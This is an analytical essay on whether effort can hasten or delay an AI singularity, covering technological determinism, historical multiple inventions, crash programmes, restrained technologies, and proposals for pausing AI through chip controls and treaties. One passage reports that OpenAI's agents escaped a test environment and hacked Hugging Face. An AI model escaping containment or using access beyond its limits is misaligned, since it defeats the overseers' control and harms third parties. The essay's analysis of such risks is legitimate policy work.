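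The spending is also ambiguous evidence that people chose the date. Most of it came after ChatGPT launched in late 2022 and it became clear that a great many people wanted these systems. Companies were seeking profits, as someone who thinks incentives fix the date would expect. If people began to try really hard at about that time, Goertzel's ten years would end around 2032, and his prediction could still come true.

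### Trends that ran through wars

Kurzweil sees little need for a special effort. He has often pointed out that the amount of computing a dollar buys kept increasing through two world wars, the Great Depression and the Cold War, as if nothing people did could change the trend.

None of those events was an attempt to stop computing, and during the Second World War governments paid for some of the first electronic computers. Quite a long delay would also be hard to see on Kurzweil's charts. Computing per dollar doubled about every three years before 1950, so a three-year standstill would have halved the value at every later date. Few readers would notice a factor of two on an axis that covers many powers of ten, with machines scattered on both sides of the line.

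The smooth curve also depended on a growing number of researchers, which Bloom and his colleagues counted. Chip companies could have stopped hiring them but had strong commercial reasons not to. Those reasons are a better argument for a fixed date than the smoothness of the curve.

### The Mechanize thesis

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) develop that argument in *The future of AI is already written*. In their view, people will build "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever they choose now. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor.

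Half of the case for a fixed date is that physical constraints limit how technology can develop. Each invention depends on earlier ones, and inventors who don't know of each other often invent the same device at about the same time. Whole societies also converge. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years, but when Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

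The other half of the argument is about incentives. Barnett and colleagues accept that societies can restrict a technology when a substitute works about as well, as many did with nuclear power. They think restriction fails when a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, as nuclear weapons did. AI could raise productivity in every kind of work, so a country that refused it would soon fall far behind.

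By the same reasoning, they expect AI that replaces workers instead of assisting them. Someone with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room to clean it, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Human cloning has been feasible for about a generation and nobody has developed it, but they consider this weak evidence against their view because cloning would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage.

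None of this fixes a date. Barnett and colleagues say that barriers can delay the outcome, and that the real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so. They favour hastening it, which makes sense only if effort can change the date. They expect full automation to bring abundance and medical cures, and they end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

Their one example of timing in AI is GPT-4. They estimate that enough computing power to train such a model became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022, which suggests that inventions follow soon after their prerequisites. But they inferred the 2020 date from the revenue of Nvidia, the chip designer, and that revenue depends on how many chips customers choose to buy. If a government or company had ordered enough chips earlier, the computing power might have been available sooner.

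### The published replies

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, compares the thesis to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. On the Aztec example, he points out that people in Mesoamerica knew about the wheel. They put wheels on toys and built long, wide roads, but never used carts. Some historians blame the lack of suitable animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs.

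This is good evidence that isolated societies don't always adopt the same technologies in the same order, but weaker evidence about rivals in close contact. The Aztecs could do without carts, steel and gunpowder as long as none of their neighbours had them, whereas AI companies constantly watch one another.

Drago's more relevant examples come from the history of AI. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, though keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit with a billion-dollar pledge from donors who expected no return. Most of its staff didn't expect ChatGPT to succeed. Drago concludes that decisions like these brought general intelligence decades closer, and notes that experts' timelines have become ten times shorter since 2020.

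The shorter timelines don't support the view that effort moved the date, because forecasts would also have shortened if the date had always been early and experts had been slow to notice. The decisions are better evidence, since at least some of the early money came from people who weren't responding to ordinary commercial incentives. But Google and others already had large AI laboratories, and nobody knows whether they would have taken two more years or twenty to reach the same point.

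Drago also objects that the Mechanize thesis can't be tested. Under the thesis, any powerful technology that people develop was inevitable, and any that they don't develop can't have offered a decisive advantage. The Mechanize treatment of cloning is open to this objection. Barnett and colleagues could answer it by stating in advance how large an advantage people would have to leave unused, and for how long, before the thesis failed.

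Drago is less convincing when he asks why a company would recruit people to bring about the inevitable. He compares such a company to Karl Marx, who called revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet urging people to start one. But people can consistently work to bring forward something that would happen anyway, and Yudkowsky took this position in his early writings.

Other critics accept more of the determinism. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technological determinist, points out that plenty of water never reaches the valley floor, because some sits in mountain lakes and some has stayed frozen for over a million years. The Amish have likewise resisted modern incentives for generations. The essay also argues that how an outcome comes about matters even when the outcome is fixed. Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent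 slowly and peacefully, while hundreds of thousands of people died when India became independent.

The same essay accepts that delay harms people, such as those who die on the roads while unions fight self-driving cars. It argues that Barnett and colleagues should openly weigh such losses against the risk of giving society less time to prepare, instead of presenting their own choice to speed things up as inevitable.

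A much older complaint is about the form technologies take. According to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*, household refrigerators run on electric motors instead of burning gas because the electricity industry influenced what consumers bought, not because electricity was bound to win. But either design would have kept food cold, so the example shows that people can change a technology's design. It doesn't show that they can change when the technology arrives.

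Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the thesis wrongly treats humanity's lack of coordination as permanent. He argues that humanity could become coordinated enough to choose deliberately which technologies to develop. This is a real gap in the argument, but the objection doesn't help with the next few years unless coordination improves faster than AI does.

### How competition narrows the choice

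The political scientist Allan Dafoe, now at Google DeepMind, offers a version of determinism that explains when it should hold. His 2015 article *On Technological Determinism* argues that those who stress human choice and those who stress the force of technology can both be right, at different scales. A household or firm can choose fairly freely which tools it uses this year, but that freedom shrinks over many decades and across many competing societies.

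Dafoe argues that military and economic competition drives groups to adopt new technologies. According to a historian's saying, a technology only opens a door and doesn't force anyone to walk through. Dafoe told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2025 that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Many groups can ignore a new technology at first, but if one of them uses it to gain an advantage, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to that group.

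On this account, determinism is a matter of degree. Competitive pressure is strong when an advantage is large, arrives quickly and comes at a rival's expense, and weak when the advantage is small or slow to arrive. It has little influence on features that don't affect who wins, such as what powers a refrigerator. Dafoe thinks people should still try to shape technology, but should put their effort where it can have a lasting effect and avoid areas where competition will cancel it out.

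The amount of competition also changes over time. PoliSciData, a site that summarises political science research, describes a study which found that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread more widely among them. Changes in the distribution of power came before changes in the speed of adoption, which suggests that competition was the cause. The study covers only adoption, though, and invention may work differently. If invention responds the same way, the date of a singularity depends partly on world politics, which people affect, though seldom with that date in mind.

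### Who would have to choose

"People can change the date" may mean that humanity could do so if everyone acted together. Hardly anyone denies this, and even Barnett and colleagues accept that delay is possible. Leading AI models need enormous numbers of chips, so progress would slow sharply if every government and company agreed to stop making the chips.

It is much less certain that competing states and firms would slow down. Each might prefer a later date for everyone and still refuse to be the only one to wait. Vinge described this situation when he argued that a ban only ensures someone else gets there first. His argument shows only that the power to delay a singularity is divided among actors who may not trust each other to use it, not that humanity lacks that power.

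Competition also makes it easier to bring the date forward than to push it back. If $T_i$ is the date on which developer $i$ would reach a milestone, the world reaches it at

$$T = \min(T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_n)$$

Suppose three companies would get there in January 2028, July 2028 and January 2029. If the leader stops for good, the date moves back by only six months, and if the second company stops as well, by a year. But the leader can bring the date forward by a year on its own. Goertzel needed only one generous funder, while anyone who wants a long delay has to persuade every serious competitor. If the leader stopped, the delay would be somewhat longer than the formula gives, because the companies behind it copy its methods and use its success to raise money.

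How much one person can change the date depends on the size of the field. If 10,000 equally productive researchers would need ten years to reach a milestone, and progress is proportional to their number, losing one of them would delay it by about nine hours. If the field had only 50 researchers and would also need ten years, losing one would delay it by about ten weeks. One more person working on AI could therefore have made a much larger difference in 2000 than now, if the field was working on the right problem.

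Averages like these hide large differences between people. Drago cites reports that Meta offered one AI researcher a billion dollars, then a billion and a half when the researcher refused. Meta evidently believed that this person could change its position in the race. Hiring the researcher would have much less effect on the date of a singularity, because the researcher would otherwise have done similar work for a competitor.

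Some people are also in positions where a single decision matters enormously. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm. If he had reported an attack and his superiors had responded with a nuclear strike, the resulting war could have set computing back by decades. Petrov may have unintentionally affected the date of a singularity more than anyone who has tried to change it.

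## Technologies that were hastened, delayed or given up

Governments have brought some technologies forward by years, and people have left others unused for decades. If physics and incentives fixed the dates of inventions, nobody could hurry or stop a technology by this much. Rivals do often reach the same invention at about the same time, as we would expect if the dates were fixed, and this is part of the Mechanize founders' case.

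### Inventions with more than one inventor

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. For example, Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both worked out calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office with the telephone a few hours before Elisha Gray. Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" (quoted in Kelly 2010).

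An invention can be inevitable without having a fixed date, and some entries on the list are decades apart. Gregor Mendel worked out the laws of heredity by 1865, but hardly anyone noticed, and three botanists rediscovered them in 1900. Someone was probably always going to find them, but a similar delay of 35 years would move a milestone from 2027 to 2062.

The sociologist Robert Merton went further than Ogburn and Thomas. In a 1961 paper that *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". The chemist Henry Cavendish, for instance, left many discoveries unpublished, and later scientists made them again. On this view, a discovery with only one discoverer is the exception that needs explaining, and often the reason may be that everyone else stopped looking once the first person had published. That is plausible, but it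 makes the theory hard to test, because discoveries made by one person then fit it about as well as those made by several.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed out that historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed. Nobody can therefore say how many capable people must work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. He warned that if funders cut the number of people working on a problem, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable" for a while. He also thought that a genius does the work of a considerable number of lesser scientists, who would eventually have made the same discoveries together. Both points imply that people can change when a discovery happens even if they can't prevent it.

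Lists of examples don't show how common simultaneous discovery is. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy looked for studies that counted it and found low rates for ordinary research. In structural biology, separate teams worked out the structure of the same protein in 2.9% of cases. If a scientist drops an idea and the chance that someone else will publish it is 2–3% each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have published it after twenty years. Important ideas attract more people, so Clancy also tried 10% a year, which lowers the figure to 12%. At that rate, other scientists would publish half of the abandoned ideas within about seven years.

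Major inventions often have rival inventors. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter examined about 190 important inventions from 1800 to 1970. More than one person had made a plausible attempt at 105 of them (55%), and 72 (38%) had more than one success or near-success. These counts are generous in places. The transistor, for example, is included because Julius Lilienfeld applied for a patent on a similar idea in 1926, more than twenty years before Bell Labs did, though he probably never built one. Even so, both percentages fall well short of Lemley's claim, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, that two or more teams invent almost all significant technologies at nearly the same time.

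### Inventions that came late or never came

Chance alone can produce a long list of simultaneous inventions. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded people each reaching for one of a thousand apples. On average, two people will grab the same apple in 184 cases, three or more will in another 80, and 368 apples will be left on the tree. A list of simultaneous inventions corresponds to the 264 apples grabbed by more than one person. It leaves out inventions that nobody made, so it can't show how many possible inventions people have missed.

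Some inventions appeared long after people could have made them. Weavers passed the shuttle through the threads by hand for thousands of years before John Kay built the flying shuttle in 1733, which required little more than wood and string. Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* mentions similar puzzles about the bicycle, the cotton gin and the threshing machine, but says that a wait needs explaining only if it was abnormally long. A bicycle, for instance, isn't much use without decent roads. The flying shuttle's delay is harder to explain, because weavers everywhere would have gained from it.

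Kelly acknowledges in *Progression of the Inevitable* that a convincing proof of inevitability would require rerunning history and getting the same result. The nearest thing to a rerun is a period when politics split scientists into separate groups. During the First World War, scientists cited the other side's papers 85% less often, and the two sides' research topics grew less similar every year. Soviet and American mathematicians' work also diverged during the Cold War. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on a kind of problem that had stumped him for twenty years.

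Clancy concludes that the major advances in knowledge are robust but the minor ones are not. Machines that can do research would surely be a major advance. Many companies already want them, whereas few people foresaw the importance of Mendel's work on peas. But twenty years is a long time for progress to stall, and even robust advances could come at very different speeds.

Historians of technology tend to reject inevitability altogether. The 1998 column in MIT Technology Review reports that they consider the idea "laughable" and see choice and conflict at every stage. The biologist Jerry Coyne raised a similar objection to Kelly's comparison of technology to evolution, replying that evolution itself depends on chance (cited in Zimmerman, 2026).

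The historians' evidence is often about design, as with the gas refrigerator. Servel, an American company, sold gas models from the 1920s. They were quiet and had few moving parts, but General Electric and other makers of electric models had far more money for development and advertising. The column's other argument is more relevant to dates. If everyone believes that a trend is inescapable, nobody resists it, and the belief comes true. Goertzel hoped to use the same effect by persuading people that a singularity could come early.

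### Two crash programmes

The atomic bomb and the COVID-19 vaccines are the clearest cases of governments making a technology arrive sooner. The last row of the table gives rough estimates.

| | Atomic bomb | COVID-19 vaccines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting knowledge | Nuclear fission, discovered in 1938, and British calculations that a bomb was feasible | Decades of work on mRNA and research on related coronaviruses |
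| Money | \$2 billion, or roughly \$35 billion today | About \$18 billion from the main US programme by late 2020 |
| Time taken | About three years | Under 11 months from the virus's genome to the first authorisation |
| Time without the push | Seven to nine years, perhaps many more | Perhaps two to four years |

The American government built secret factories across the country and spent \$2 billion on the atomic bomb without congressional oversight, as Mahncke recounts in *Racing for the Bomb* (2003). No other country made a comparable effort during the war. Germany considered one but decided against it in 1942, because a bomb would cost too much and probably come too late to affect the outcome.

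Without the Manhattan Project, the first atomic bomb might have arrived between 1949 and 1951, four to six years later than it did. This estimate assumes that no government would have started in earnest until the war ended in 1945, and that the work would then have gone as fast as it did in the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb four years after the war, or in Britain, which took nearly six years from its decision to build one. The true delay could have been much longer, because both countries already knew that a bomb would work and Soviet spies had stolen American designs. A government at peace might also have refused to pay for one.

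Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* argues that American leaders would have rejected such an expensive project if it hadn't seemed useful against Germany. They feared a German bomb, but Germany had given up trying to build one and had only a modest research programme. It surrendered ten weeks before the first American test. Competition did bring the date forward, as a determinist would expect, but better intelligence about Germany's programme in 1942 might have delayed the American bomb by years.

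Money couldn't have produced an atomic bomb at just any date. Ord (2022) grades the steps by difficulty. The easiest would have taken almost any major power less than a year, while the hardest required either many years of scientific enquiry around the world or the largest industrial project ever undertaken. A government can pay for a huge industrial project once it knows what to build, but ordering the discovery of fission in 1930 would have been far harder.

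Scientists also had most of the knowledge they needed for the COVID-19 vaccines. Moderna settled on its design within days of seeing the genome in January 2020, so nearly all the remaining time went on testing and manufacturing. The US government paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, which let companies build up production during the trials. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps, took about four years in the 1960s. The COVID-19 vaccines were faster partly because technology had improved and partly because of the pandemic itself, since a trial gives results sooner when many people are catching the disease.

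The COVID-19 vaccines could have come even sooner with human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch a disease. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, such trials might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Nobody ran one for a COVID-19 vaccine until several vaccines had been approved. Medical ethics boards had long been wary of challenge trials, and the pandemic didn't change that quickly enough.

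Both programmes support Goertzel's claim that effort can change a date, but only for problems that people broadly knew how to solve, which wasn't true of general intelligence in 2010. Developers today have a much clearer idea of what to build, but the four technology companies already plan capital spending for 2026 of about twenty times the Manhattan Project's cost in today's money, so another crash programme would probably add less than the Manhattan Project did.

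### Technologies that people left unused

Scottish researchers announced Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997. Nobody is known to have cloned a person in the three decades since. Ord told Wiblin that this would have astonished the intellectuals of 1880 to 1920, who widely assumed that once people could alter future generations, everyone would do it. Ord's explanation is that "we stopped wanting to do it", whereas those intellectuals would have guessed that inspectors were watching laboratories in every country. He thinks forecasters underrate moral change because they assume that everyone follows narrow incentives. A forecaster who assumed that about England before women's suffrage would have predicted that men would never share the vote.

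Norms are only part of the explanation, because many countries have also banned reproductive cloning and demand for it was never large. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and few parents would accept such odds to have an otherwise ordinary child. The norm also drew on the history of eugenics, which lost its respectability largely because of forced sterilisation and Nazi crimes. This example therefore doesn't show that people can develop an equally strong norm before a disaster.

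Heritable gene editing was a harder test of the norm because it could prevent disease. Scientists at an international summit in 2015 called it irresponsible to go ahead before they had settled the safety questions and reached broad agreement. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Scientists have mostly held back since then, but by 2025 start-ups were raising money for research on editing embryos.

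Cost explains much more of the retreat from supersonic passenger flight, since Concorde burned a lot of fuel and carried few passengers throughout its 27 years in service. Government decisions also contributed. The US Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and two years later regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise, which removed many of the routes on which such an aircraft might have made money. The ban was more than fifty years old when President Trump ordered regulators to lift it in 2025.

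People's choices raised the cost of nuclear power, so the effects of choice and cost are hard to separate. AI Impacts reports that safety oversight made American plants ten times more expensive to build. Until about 1970, the cost per kilowatt fell by a constant fraction each time the world's nuclear capacity doubled. Regulation and public opposition then reduced the number of new plants, so builders had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaply. Italy closed its plants after a referendum in 1987, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its own. But France kept using nuclear power, so these decisions held back the technology without stopping it.

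Geoengineering may be the most tempting of the three cases AI Impacts investigated, ahead of nuclear power and challenge trials. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet might cost \$1–10 billion a year and bring benefits worth a thousand times as much. Researchers proposed it in 1974, but most climate scientists avoided the subject for three decades. The editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. Opponents have still stopped even small experiments. They often object that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but it is difficult to show this without experiments.

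According to AI Impacts, the main reason to doubt that these cases show resistance to temptation is that it isn't clear who was tempted. The benefits of a cooler planet would be spread across the world, and no company could charge for most of them. Pfizer would have gained little from selling its vaccine a month earlier, since demand was unlikely to disappear. A regulator has even less reason to hurry, because people blame it for approving something harmful but rarely for rejecting something good.

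### How closely AI resembles these cases

The features that made restraint easier are mostly missing from AI. The table gives rough judgements.

| Technology | Military value | Profit for developers | Ease of copying | Visibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic bomb | Enormous | Little | Hard | Secret during the war |
| Human cloning and gene editing | Little | Small | Feasible for a skilled clinic | Low |
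| Supersonic airliners | Little | Poor | Hard | High |
| Nuclear power | Some, through shared materials | Moderate | Hard | High |
| Geoengineering | Little | Small | Feasible for a large country | Low for research, high for use |
| Leading AI models | High | Potentially enormous | Hard to build, easy to copy once built | High for data centres, low for what they are doing |

None of the technologies that people held back offered both a large military advantage and large profits. The atomic bomb, which had the greatest military value, was hastened. Biological weapons are a partial exception. The United States gave them up in 1969 and most countries later agreed to a ban, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing the treaty.

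AI could be easier to restrain than gene editing because a data centre large enough to train a leading model is hard to hide. However, AI Impacts points out that inspectors could recognise a nuclear plant early in its construction, whereas a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

A norm for AI research would also have to work differently from the taboo on geoengineering, which held back a small field before many people had built careers in it. AI already employs a huge number of researchers. Ord proposes a narrower norm, against research that makes AI systems more capable by making their reasoning impossible for people to follow. This might be easier to establish because it would leave most AI research alone, but for the same reason it probably wouldn't delay a singularity by much.

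A norm against building superhuman AI would be harder to maintain than the norm on gene editing, because everyone might have to follow it. He Jiankui affected only three children when he broke the gene-editing norm, but one developer who built an AI that could improve itself would end the delay for the whole world. AI Impacts similarly argues that safety rules as strict as those on nuclear power might not be enough if a single system could endanger everyone.

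### The missing failures

These cases can't show how often restraint works. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* is a deliberate search for cases in which people could have gained a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for others. It leaves out failed attempts at restraint. In 1139, for example, a church council forbade Christians to use crossbows against one another, but they kept using them. Without a count of such failures, we can't tell whether six successes, say, came from eight attempts or two hundred.

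A larger sample would help if someone chose the cases without knowing how they turned out. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists more than a dozen other candidates that its researchers haven't investigated, including airships, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and the use of nuclear explosives in construction. Some of these may simply not have been worth the money. The cases also provide less evidence than their number suggests because they overlap. Much the same moral objections apply to cloning and gene editing, for example.

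Many efforts to hold back a technology are still unresolved. In 2017, someone could have counted the restraint on heritable gene editing as a complete success, but the following year He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited as embryos.

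## Ways of moving the date now, and how far they might move it

AI developers need chips, money, researchers and better algorithms, so changing the date of a milestone requires changing the supply or use of at least one of these. In 2026, company heads, politicians and more than a thousand employees of AI companies called for slower progress. So far progress has sped up instead, with METR's time horizon doubling about twice as fast as it did up to early 2025.

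### Who controls the inputs

Chips are the easiest input to restrict because so few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch firm ASML alone supplies the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. If governments blocked sales of new chips, the growth of computing power would slow within months, but developers would keep the chips they already had. Limits on chipmaking equipment, which Ord suggested to Wiblin, would probably take years to have much effect because existing factories would keep making chips. An order limiting how companies use the chips they own would be the fastest measure and could take effect in days.

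Money for AI comes from a few very large companies, their investors and their customers. A financial panic could stop new data centres, but the existing ones would keep running, so models would probably improve for at least another year.

Researchers could stop work tomorrow, and few people have the skills to replace them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a proposal for enforcing an international agreement, would bar companies and individuals from research that advances the most capable models, but let them keep serving existing ones. The proposal also forecasts that AI will automate much of this research. Restricting chips would then become more important relative to restricting people, because the AI systems doing the research run on chips.

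Nobody controls an algorithm once its inventor has published it. Companies can keep new methods secret, but staff take them to new jobs and spies steal files. Competitors also use "distillation", training their own model on a better model's answers.

### Halting progress and slowing it

A halt delays every later milestone by the same amount, whereas a slower pace delays distant milestones more than near ones. Suppose the time horizon starts at 27 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months. The horizon needs about 2.6 doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours and 6.2 to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. The table is calculated from these assumptions and is not a forecast.

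| | Months to 167 hours | Months to 2,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current pace | 9 | 22 |
| Twelve-month halt, then current pace | 21 | 34 |
| Half the current pace | 19 | 45 |
| Twice the current pace | 5 | 11 |

The halt causes a longer delay than halving the pace for milestones below about 270 hours, but a shorter one for milestones above that. Halving the pace delays the 2,000-hour date by 22 months, while doubling it brings the date forward by only 11. Speeding up by a given factor therefore moves the date less than slowing down by the same factor, though competition makes speeding up easier to arrange.

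The later a slowdown starts, the less it delays the date. If the pace halves in November 2027 instead of now, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours about ten months late instead of 22, because more than half of the doublings will have happened by then.

### Chip export rules

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies responded partly by using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres instead of importing them. The United States then began requiring exporters, from 19 November 2026, to have licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

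According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Moonshot has an interest in how strict the rule looks, but a delay of that size is at least plausible. The think tank CNAS had earlier projected that the cost of training a model of any given ability would halve every six months, or fall about a thousandfold in five years, and that developers limited to older chips would face a roughly tenfold disadvantage by 2027. At that rate of decline, a tenfold difference in cost amounts to a delay of about twenty months.

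A twenty-month delay in China would delay a singularity by less than twenty months, and perhaps not at all, because the first developer to reach a milestone sets the date, and at present that developer is likely to be American. Export controls affect the date mainly by widening the American lead, which gives the US government more time in which it could slow its own companies without letting China overtake them.

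### Proposals for slowing American companies

Companies have trouble slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and that OpenAI paused its model training. Its competitors carried on. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each gains by racing, whatever the others do.

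A week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that now has 1,171 signatures. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. The statement asks the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This is a request for the ability to slow down, which is weaker than a request to slow down.

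Five members of the AI Futures Project thought the US government could already act. In *How to pace the US frontier*, which they wrote in about a week and called tentative, they set out four rules it could impose on American companies.

| Rule | How it would work | A weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary halt | Companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers | They can prepare training data for later, and engineers keep making models cheaper to run |
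| Computing quotas | At least 70% goes to outside customers and 25% to safety research that companies must publish | Most of the extra time comes early, before AI is at its most dangerous |
| Older models only | Companies may use AI in their AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
| Limit on risk | Outside assessors estimate each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, and the company must stay below, say, 1% a month | The estimates are subjective, so companies and officials can put pressure on the assessors |

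The second rule requires publication because regulators can't easily tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and much work is both. A company that has to publish its results gains little by passing off capabilities research as safety research, because its competitors benefit too.

The quotas would leave 5% of a company's computing power for improving its models. In the earlier formula that gave labour and computing equal weight, cutting computing to a quarter halves research effort. The quotas would therefore more than halve research effort at any company that now uses over a fifth of its computing power to improve its models. This assumes that the safety research doesn't help much with capabilities, which the AI Futures Project doubts.

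The group estimates that China's raw capabilities are four to eight months behind those of the United States. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers would have no newer American models to distil and fewer American methods to copy. On this estimate, the United States could delay the date by about a year at most before it had to choose between resuming and losing its lead. An international agreement could delay the date by years and perhaps decades.

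### Plan A

The same group, the AI Futures Project, had described such an agreement a month earlier in *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They open AI research to public view, modify data centres so that the chips can run models but not train them, and negotiate limits on AI progress and robot production. The group recommends this plan but doesn't predict that it will happen. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan reflects the view that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down. Goertzel and the founders of Mechanize hold a similar view about the date, though they wanted to bring it forward.

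The ten-year delay in Plan A depends on governments cooperating as they do in the story, so it isn't an estimate of what a real treaty would achieve. In Plan A, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030, but four months after publishing it, the group forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If the new forecast is right, governments would have much less time to negotiate than they have in the story.

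A reader who admired the scenario objected to its politics. The scenario assumes that by 2028 American leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view that there is a race to superintelligence, and will base their China policy on it. The reader thought politicians might more easily decide to take over the AI companies, which the scenario leaves out. The criticism seems fair if the plan is a prediction, but less so if the plan is meant to give governments something to adopt once they are worried enough.

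### A pause, a moratorium or a ban

Ord prefers a moratorium on superintelligence to a pause, because a pause ends by default, while a moratorium continues until people decide there is a good enough case for lifting it. He told Wiblin that humanity hasn't established that superintelligence would be safe or that anyone has the right to create it. A long moratorium may also become easier for governments to maintain, as people get used to it and investors stop betting on its end. But he accepts that it could provoke a backlash, or leave many developers waiting just below the limit, ready to race when it ends.

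A pause adds a known number of months to the date, but the length of a moratorium depends on its exit conditions, and experts don't agree on what those should be. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying American and Chinese experts about the main risks and how to address them, but predicts that for now their answers would conflict, with no clear majority. If governments waited for a consensus, the moratorium could last a very long time.

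Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill that, according to Common Dreams, would halt advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules, and would ban superintelligence altogether. The delay from the halt would depend on how fast the government could set up the agency. Yudkowsky and Soares call for a worldwide ban, arguing that a superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone.

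### Whether a delay would hold

The usual objection to slowing down is that rivals would catch up. A US Treasury official said in September, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). Chinese critics have called the American proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Each country can cite the other's suspicion as a reason not to slow down.

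The objection is weaker for short delays than for long ones. *America First* argues that only the United States can currently produce a leading model, and asks whether it could slow the whole field by itself. The catch-up estimate suggests it could for about a year. A slowdown might even leave American companies further ahead, if they used the extra time to improve their security. The AI Futures Project thinks China could steal a superhuman system soon after these companies built one, because their security isn't good enough to stop a foreign government.

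Another problem is that companies can stockpile chips during a pause. Suppose half of AI progress comes from more computing power and half from better algorithms, and that a twelve-month halt stops companies from training models but not from buying chips. When the halt ends, they can immediately use the extra year's worth of computing power, which shrinks the net delay to perhaps six months. If companies can keep selling access to existing models during the halt, the revenue adds to the stockpile by paying for more chips.

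Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", an arrangement meant to ensure that neither side could benefit from its stockpile if the agreement collapsed. Limits on chipmaking equipment would address the same problem earlier by keeping the stockpile small. Both are much harder to arrange than a simple halt, which is a reason to think that the simplest measures would delay the date by less time than they last.

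Algorithms would also keep improving. CNAS projects that a model that costs \$1 billion to train today would cost \$1 million in five years, so a rule that applied only to the most expensive training runs would soon cover very little. Better chips, which governments could restrict, account for part of that fall. The rest comes from research on algorithms, and most new ideas have to be tested on large numbers of chips. Restrictions on computing would therefore slow progress in algorithms too, though by how much is uncertain.

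Finally, governments would need to know whether others were complying. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause at a conference in November, the entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". That may be true if the ban lasts until a dangerous model can be trained on a few machines. It's less true today, because leading developers need huge data centres, and auditors with the same access as employees could check what a handful of companies were doing.

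Checking a rival government is harder, because it might have chips that inspectors don't know about. Ord points out that most people who call verification impossible have spent less than a day thinking about it. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union proved to each other that they were giving up nuclear bombers by sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces on the runway for the other side's spy planes to see. Ord suggests that rival governments could destroy matching numbers of chips in a similar way. This would prove that particular chips were gone, but it wouldn't show how many were left, and nobody knows how many have already been smuggled into China.

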